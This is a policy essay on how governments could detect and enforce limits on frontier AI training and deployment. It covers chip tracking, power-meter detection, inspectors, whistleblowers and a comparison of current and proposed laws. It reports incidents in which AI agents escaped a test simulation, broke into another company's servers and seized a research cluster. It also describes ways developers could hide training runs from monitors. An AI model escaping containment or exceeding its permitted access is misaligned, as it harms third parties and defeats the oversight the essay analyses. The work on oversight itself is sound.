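*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters also have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Sales records alone hadn't been enough. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That much power could run over a million H100s. The estimate rests on the firm's own data, but even a tenth of that capacity would be enough for several frontier training runs.

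The November rule depends on who the customer is, not on what the customer trains. A safety authority could still use the same reports to find customers with enough chips for a training run that needs approval.

These reports are least useful when a developer owns its data centre, because the developer is then reporting on itself. An authority could instead keep records of chips from the factory onward, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips.

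Existing records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count in which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days.

Records also go out of date when owners move chips. The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in November, would require a way to check where exported chips are, such as inspections or a signal from the chip. The US semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him that the company could do the tracking, though he has nothing from Nvidia in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately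 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to bring the chips back before inspectors arrive. Random visits would solve this, and the bill doesn't seem to rule them out.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Training usually makes power demand rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this rhythm, measured by a meter outside the operator's control, to distinguish training from ordinary use. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of the runs that operators didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each reading covered five minutes, so a data centre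 that was not training a model would set off about three false alarms a day. An authority would need to combine many readings before acting.

The power data were modelled, not measured at a real data centre, and the method needs a known site where the chips work in step. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured real hardware. They distinguished training from ordinary AI use and from other computing with 97% accuracy, but they probed only a single chip. Neither method identifies the AI model or shows whether it passed a safety test, so inspectors would have to compare the readings with the developer's declared schedule.

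Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough check called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a log of everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether the log is accurate. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a secret run. A data centre with 20,000 B200s has 43 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 12 million of these, or 29%, so inspectors can rule it out if the verified log covers more than 71% of the chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the log would have to cover more than 99.7%.

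Rerunning the work requires computers that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, and nobody has built any for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace missing technology.

Logs can also show which agents had access to what during internal use. Outsiders have examined such records with the companies' consent, as METR did with Anthropic's. Getting records without consent is much slower. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, a law that requires developers to keep specified logs and give inspectors direct access would avoid much of the argument over what a subpoena covers.

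### Inspectors and whistleblowers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An inspector at an AI company could watch a checkpoint test, ask why a run continued after a bad result and check what an agent's computer is connected to. Visits from outside are less informative because a company can prepare for them, and they are also easy to neglect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever done so.

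Inspectors can't look everywhere, so they depend on employees to tell them where to look. A whistleblower can reveal a skipped test or a secret model that satellites can't detect. A report is more likely when more people know about the breach. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87% with 200 people but only 10% with ten. A company could therefore hide a model used by a small team much more easily than one used by its whole staff. The chance of a report will fall further if AI agents take over work that people now do, because fewer employees will see what happens.

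The law also has to make reporting worth the risk. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws would have helped him little because they cover reports of illegal acts, and the dangers he feared weren't illegal. A mandatory gate would partly fix this, since skipping it would break the law. But legislators can still leave people out. Late amendments to California's law narrowed the group it protects, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

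Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A 10% share of a $1 billion fine would be $100 million, far more than the equity that Kokotajlo risked.

### Why secret training is getting harder to find

The arithmetic above is for training at a single site. If a developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally between ten sites, each would need only 570 B200s and about 1.1 MW. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve and warn that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings.

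Better training methods have the same effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP using about 640 B200s instead of 5,700. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so on the hardware available by then, the run might need only half a megawatt.

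An authority could try to slow these improvements by restricting research, but small experiments are even harder to find than small training runs. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, which takes much less computation than training it to the same level from scratch. From the outside, this looks like a customer asking many questions. The stronger model's provider is in the best position to notice, so an authority might require it to report customers who collect answers on a very large scale. If people can download the stronger model, they can collect answers on their own computers, and no provider will have a record of it.

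During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, so its power readings may resemble those of ordinary use. The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues detect comes from chips updating a model in step, so their results don't show how well a meter would detect reinforcement learning. Inspectors would need access to logs or code to find out whether anyone was using the results of the model's attempts to change its weights.

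### Stopping and punishing a breach

Once an authority discovers an unapproved training run, it can order either the developer or the data centre to stop it. The data centre can cut power to the chips within minutes. Belfield proposes penalties for both companies if they are at fault, which would give the data centre a reason to check for approval before it rents out thousands of chips. The authority should also order the developer to secure or delete any saved checkpoints, because otherwise the run could resume elsewhere.

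A hosted release is almost as easy to stop. Anthropic cut off all Fable 5 users after the US government's directive in June 2026, though the government was enforcing export controls, not a safety gate.

If a developer uses a model internally without permission, only the developer can stop that use quickly, so the authority needs the power to inspect, order a halt and check that the halt happened. California had no such procedure for the Hugging Face incident. It sued OpenAI four months later under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, seeking penalties and a court order. A lawsuit can punish a company and change its conduct, but it is too slow to stop an agent that can break into a network in five hours.

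Fines have to be larger to deter breaches that are hard to detect. Suppose two months of unapproved internal use is worth $500 million to a developer, and the authority has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the fine is above $5 billion. If inspectors and whistleblowers raise the chance to 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion is enough. Better detection allows a fine of realistic size to deter the breach, and a halt order would make the breach even less profitable.

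An authority can't undo the publication of a model's weights. It can fine the developer and ask websites to remove the file, but people will keep their copies. The threat of a fine can deter a large company, which has a lot to lose. It is a weaker deterrent for a small company, which may not be able to pay for the harm, and for an employee who leaks the weights, who certainly can't. The authority should therefore seek a court order to stop publication if it has credible evidence that a developer plans to break the rule.

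### Developers abroad

A government can bar a foreign company's service from its market and fine the company's local subsidiary, but it can do little about a foreign developer that has no local business and publishes its weights, because local users can still download them.

The main remaining source of leverage is access to chips, which Belfield would make conditional on oversight. He points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear suppliers restrict each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The November rule shows that the United States can use chip sales to influence data centres in other countries, but that this can be slow. The rule gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence, long enough to finish a training run. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and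 running their models abroad.

### Verification between countries

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

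The proposal aims to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental work, so it is much stricter than a gate. OpenAI's gpt-oss took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agreement would have banned it, although OpenAI had found it fairly harmless in a worst-case test. Scher and colleagues say the limit is low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also want to restrict some AI research, since better methods would otherwise undermine the limit.

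Scher and colleagues concede that their plan could leak secrets, give governments tools for repression and end the American lead in AI, but argue that uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse in all these respects and might kill everyone. This argument persuades only people who consider that danger substantial, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither government currently does.

Koopmanschap and Barten make a more technical criticism of eight international proposals, including this one. They find that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, although the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as thresholds drop. Their analysis doesn't cover what should happen after a violation or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The unused inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest that these political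 questions could be harder than the technical ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six separate ways to check compliance with rules such as a requirement to test powerful models before wide deployment. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Countries could start using those three soon, but their success depends on how well the people involved keep secrets. The hardware methods could give stronger assurance, but a determined government could probably get around them until engineers solve many remaining problems. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to projects that use thousands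 of chips for months, which would spare small developers but miss small dangerous runs.

### Which gates could work now

A government could already enforce a requirement to show safety before external release, since it can see the service, test it as a customer and order the company to withdraw it. It could also enforce a requirement for approval of large training runs at known data centres in its territory. It would find most of those runs through reports from cloud providers and visits to the few companies that own their data centres, and inspectors can check security before a run starts. A requirement to show safety before releasing weights would work for established companies, which have the most to lose from a fine, but it wouldn't stop leaks or publication abroad.

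Enforcing checkpoint tests and a gate before internal use mainly requires new legal powers. A law would have to require complete logs, give inspectors access to them and reward employees who report breaches. This needs no new technology, and nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades. Finding hidden training runs and checking foreign ones do need new technology, especially reliable chip tracking and tamper-proof meters, and agreements that don't yet exist.

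An authority that can afford only one new measure should probably put full-time inspectors inside the leading companies. The same inspectors could check the security of the weights before training, the tests during training and the agents' permissions afterwards. Employees with something to report would also know whom to approach.

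## Where existing and proposed laws place the gate

Most laws on frontier AI impose their main duties at external release, the step where they are easiest to enforce. Of the laws in force in the table below, only China's makes developers wait for official consent. The others require developers to publish or report information but let them proceed without consent.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Step that triggers the duty | What the developer needs | If it fails |
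|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (2023) | Revoked in 2025 | Planning or carrying out a run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Notification | Penalties for not reporting |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Training, then use or release | Its own safeguards and tests | Lawsuit by the state |
| EU AI Act | In force | Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, then sale in the EU | Notification, then standing duties | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal |
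| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's starts in January 2027 | Mainly release, with some duties on internal use | Published safety rules, and reports | In California, a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force | Offering a service to the public | Approval, in practice | The service can't start |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill, July version) | Since revised | Mainly release | Published report; officials can order a halt | Fine of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying a halt |
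| MONITOR Act (US Senate bill) | Introduced | Release | Approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act (US House draft) | Discussion draft | Internal use and release | Government tests and safety standards | Officials can block the release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (US Senate) | Not passed | Release | Taking part in government tests | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| ControlAI's licence | Proposal by a campaign group | Training | Approval | No training |

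### Two early American attempts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied earlier in a model's life than any current US law. A company had to tell the federal government if it was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It also had to describe how it protected the weights and give the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter and asking about training runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order before Commerce had finished the rule.

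The order gave officials no power to refuse a training run, but they could have learned a lot from six months' warning. Such warnings would have produced the record of forecasts and outcomes that an authority needs before it can sensibly refuse a run.

California's SB 1047 would have set separate duties before training and before use. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage before releasing it or using it for anything except training and reasonable evaluation. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have gone ahead. Developers would not have needed approval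 for either step, but the state's attorney general could have sued them.

This division makes sense because a developer can show that its security is adequate before training, but can show whether a model has dangerous abilities only afterwards. It would also have addressed part of the Hugging Face problem. The duty before use would not have applied because OpenAI's agents were being tested, but the duty to have a working shutdown would have applied from the start of training.

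Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, and so could miss smaller dangerous ones, and that it ignored where models would be used. The first objection has become stronger as training methods have improved, although the law Newsom signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The second is a weak objection to the bill's pre-training duties, because nobody knows at that stage where a model will be used.

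### State laws that rely on disclosure

Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces a shift in state bills from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047. The main result is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. A developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover internal use, including the danger that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and its risks by the day of release, and send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

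SB 53 covers internal use but lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A company can comply with the law by publishing a weak framework and following it.

New York came closer to a gate with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text into line with California's law. Illinois has since passed a law too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach, only a few years after OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models.

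The reporting duties have a gap that matters for internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model could break out of a company's network and into another company's servers without meeting that condition. California would then have to rely on the part of the definition that covers models deceiving their developer, which excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

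A state could close the gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI would then have had an incident to report in May 2026, when one of its teams noticed agents on the internet, six weeks before the break-in. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad, so a change there could spread.

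### The EU's exemption for research

The AI Act requires a developer to give notice once it knows that its model will cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the Act's other duties depend on placing the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business. The developer of a model above the threshold must then test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its servers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to such a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to release the model.

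Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. It also exempts models built and used only for scientific research. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening laboratories whose experiments affected nobody outside them, which was reasonable when most experiments had no outside effects.

The developers involved in the incidents of 2026 could argue that this exemption put them all outside the Act. Unreleased models did most of the damage at Hugging Face and caused two of Anthropic's four incidents. The other two happened in the kind of test that Anthropic runs before a release.

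The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to collect data. Read literally, this definition leaves out what happened with OpenAI's agents, which reached a real company's servers although OpenAI intended them to stay inside a simulation. On that reading, a developer that deliberately tests a model on the open internet has duties under the Act, while one that accidentally lets a model escape there has none. A court might look for a way to avoid such a strange result.

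The Commission can also point out that the notification duty applies during or before training, so the Act can't exempt everything that happens before release. In its guidelines, which don't bind the courts, the Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run and expects developers to assess risks throughout. This argument works better for a model that the company later sells than for one it keeps.

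A more promising route avoids the exemption. OpenAI's agents breached the company's own systems and took control of a research cluster. If those systems also protected the weights of models that OpenAI sells in Europe, the Commission could investigate whether the company had adequately secured those models, without having to decide whether the escaped model came under the Act.

By mid-October the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. Some lawyers were arguing that the exemption put such tests outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. An investigation would give the Commission a chance to establish how far the exemption extends, though an appeal could take years.

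Legislators could end the exemption earlier, when a model gets access to real accounts, real data or any network beyond the test team's computers. Universities could still use the exemption to study models on isolated machines. A developer would lose it as soon as an experiment could hurt an outsider, whether or not it planned to sell the model.

### China's test before public service

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and file the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Regulators also run their own tests and can withhold registration, so companies in effect need approval before release.

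Under a technical standard from 2024, the company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy. If testers draw 1,000 of them, the model must answer at least 90% acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it isn't supposed to answer. A model could therefore pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable for offensive remarks but would be a very weak standard for help with a biological weapon.

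China's rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China, so the strictest release gate in force would not have covered the incidents of 2026 either. China's experience shows that a country can require approval before release and still have a large AI industry. But the approval mainly concerns the content of a model's output, so that experience is weak evidence about a test for dangerous abilities.

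### The FRONTIER Act

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that members of the US House turned a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte formally joining her. The July version still shows how much depends on definitions.

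Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on the model before or when deploying it. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, except "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". Heron's developer could therefore call its preview for forty client companies an evaluation and postpone the report until the public release. A similar exception allowed thalidomide to be given to 20,000 patients in a so-called trial.

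The text counts publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, along with adding a fine-tuning service or other feature that calls for a fresh risk assessment. The developer would have to publish a new report for each modification. This covers changes that a rule about new models would miss, but a report published on the same day as the weights comes too late to keep them private.

Commerce officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but Congress would have to pass another law to lower it. When raising it, the officials would have to take better training methods into account, even though better methods are a reason to lower it.

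Larger companies would have more duties. A developer with over $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a framework and have a yearly audit. In the framework, it would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses.

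The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike a fixed limit on harm, such a cost-benefit test becomes easier to pass once the developer has paid for training.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend development, internal use or release if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. This power covers steps that the reporting duties barely apply to, but officials can use it only if they hear about a danger. An IVO would have 72 hours to pass on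 a finding of imminent risk, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed far less time than that to get through AISI's hardest network.

The July bill would have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. Developers would have gained written reasons and a right of appeal, which OpenAI lacked when the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

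Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add AI containment language to the bill because of the Hugging Face incident, Kelley reported in August (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

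### Approval at release, or only a test

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement, because a statute can set deadlines and grounds for refusal, which the administration's request to OpenAI lacked. But developers would need approval only at release, when the weights already exist and employees may have used the model for months. Like FRONTIER, MONITOR relies on independent verification organisations, so how well it works would also depend on who pays them and who can dismiss them.

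Senate leaders have been working on a less strict alternative. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a September Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state laws. The government could block the release of certain models, and the company could challenge the decision in court. Unlike a licence, this places the burden on officials rather than the developer. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

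The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever officials asked for, including the weights and training data, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Nobody could release a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

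The bill's core requirement is that developers take the test, not that they pass it. Unless officials had some other power to stop it, a developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that had done alarmingly well at building weapons. The bill leaves Congress to decide whether such releases should be blocked. Within 360 days officials would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include certification or licensing, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that even nationalisation is an option. Learning from tests before setting a pass mark is sensible when there are no agreed standards, but it made more sense in 2025, when the year of learning would have come before the incidents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September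 2026.

Handing over the weights would also give thieves a second target, the copy on a government server, so the Energy Department would need security at least as good as the developer's. Testers could avoid most of this risk by working on the developer's computers.

### SAFE AI and the next model

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It is the only one of the three new federal proposals that would have the government test models itself. Evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

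This would let evaluators examine Heron in August, before employees gave it access to the company's code. They could also notice a skipped test or talk to a worried employee. But testing a model before internal deployment would have prevented the Hugging Face incident only if an evaluation with a path to the internet counted as deployment. The final text should therefore define deployment by what the model can reach. Evaluators who spend years at one company may also grow too close to it. Rotating them regularly would help, though new evaluators take time to learn a company's systems.

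The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent broke into an organisation's systems, the organisation could recover its losses regardless of what the developer had intended. Liability covers harm that a test misses, but it does less to deter a disaster too large for the developer to pay for.

The most unusual provision would allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI, the government's testing centre, could make companies set and keep to such limits, or to limits on inputs such as compute. It could also require a set amount of human oversight, which they think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These limits would affect the next model before anyone trained it, and officials wouldn't have to forecast what that model could do. They would also matter during internal use,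 when a company might be using one model to build a much stronger one.

If companies set their own limits, they can choose ones they never expect to reach, so CAISI would need the power to reject a limit as too loose. CAISI would also have to decide what the limits measure, since a cap on compute alone becomes less effective as training methods improve.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. They consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

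If the bill became law in March 2027, tests before internal use would begin around September 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of those 18 months would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed AISI's hardest hacking test, and GPT-6 Astra, which passed it, came out only eight weeks apart.

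Officials need time to write standards and hire evaluators, so the approval requirement could wait until the tests are ready. A rushed standard could be worse than none if companies treated passing it as proof of safety. Companies could start reporting incidents, keeping logs and admitting inspectors within weeks, without a finished standard. Those duties should begin at the same time as the emergency power, because officials who hear nothing from inside a company won't know when to use that power.

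### A licence before training

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposed a training licence in *A Narrow Path* (2024). A developer would need a regulator's permission before starting a training run above a compute threshold. Operators of large data centres would need separate licences, as would companies that wanted to extend a licensed model or put it to new uses.

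This is the only proposal in the table that would routinely require consent before training. It would let officials require protection against theft before a model was trained. The data centre licence would help with enforcement, since an operator could lose it for hosting an unlicensed training run. The main objection is that officials could refuse applications based on guesses about what a model will be able to do. A regulator could answer most of this objection by judging applications mainly on security and containment. That wouldn't satisfy ControlAI, which wants to prevent some kinds of AI from being built, however well a company secures them.

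### Heron under three laws

At 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Heron's pre-training run is well above the EU's threshold but below the 10²⁶ that California, the July FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use. With only a little post-training, none of those three would cover Heron, even though it can break into well-defended networks. Suppose instead that the developer plans from the start to add 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The developer is an American company with $2 billion in revenue and customers in Europe, and the SAFE AI Act is fully in force and covers it.

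| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: developer plans the run | Must notify the Commission | Must follow its own framework | May have to keep within a growth limit |
| August: employees start using Heron | May be exempt | Must follow its own framework | Government evaluators test Heron first |
| October: forty clients get access | Duties apply if any client is in the EU | Must publish a report | Officials can block access |
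| December: developer publishes the weights | No separate consent | New report only if Heron has changed substantially | Probably another test |

The differences are greatest in August, when the company's testers discover how well Heron can hack. Under the AI Act, the developer can argue that Heron is still in development and that it doesn't have to tell anyone about the discovery yet. The Commission would disagree, but it might not know about the discovery.

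In California, the discovery belongs in the developer's next summary of risks from internal use. If the developer sent its last summary at the end of July, the next is due at the end of October, when the forty clients will have been using Heron for weeks. The emergency services office can read the summary but can't order the developer to stop.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would see the result before employees started work with Heron, and an emergency order could keep it offline if the danger were serious enough. These steps would still come too late to protect weights that had been on the company's servers since June. A growth limit might have prevented that. If the developer's largest reviewed model had used 10²⁵ FLOP and the limit allowed four times that compute, the March run would have had to stop at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

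The December row is the most worrying, because publication can't be undone. The AI Act exempts some openly published models from paperwork, but not those that pose systemic risk, so Heron's developer would keep its duties. But the developer wouldn't need anyone's permission to upload the weights, and a later order from the Commission to withdraw Heron wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.
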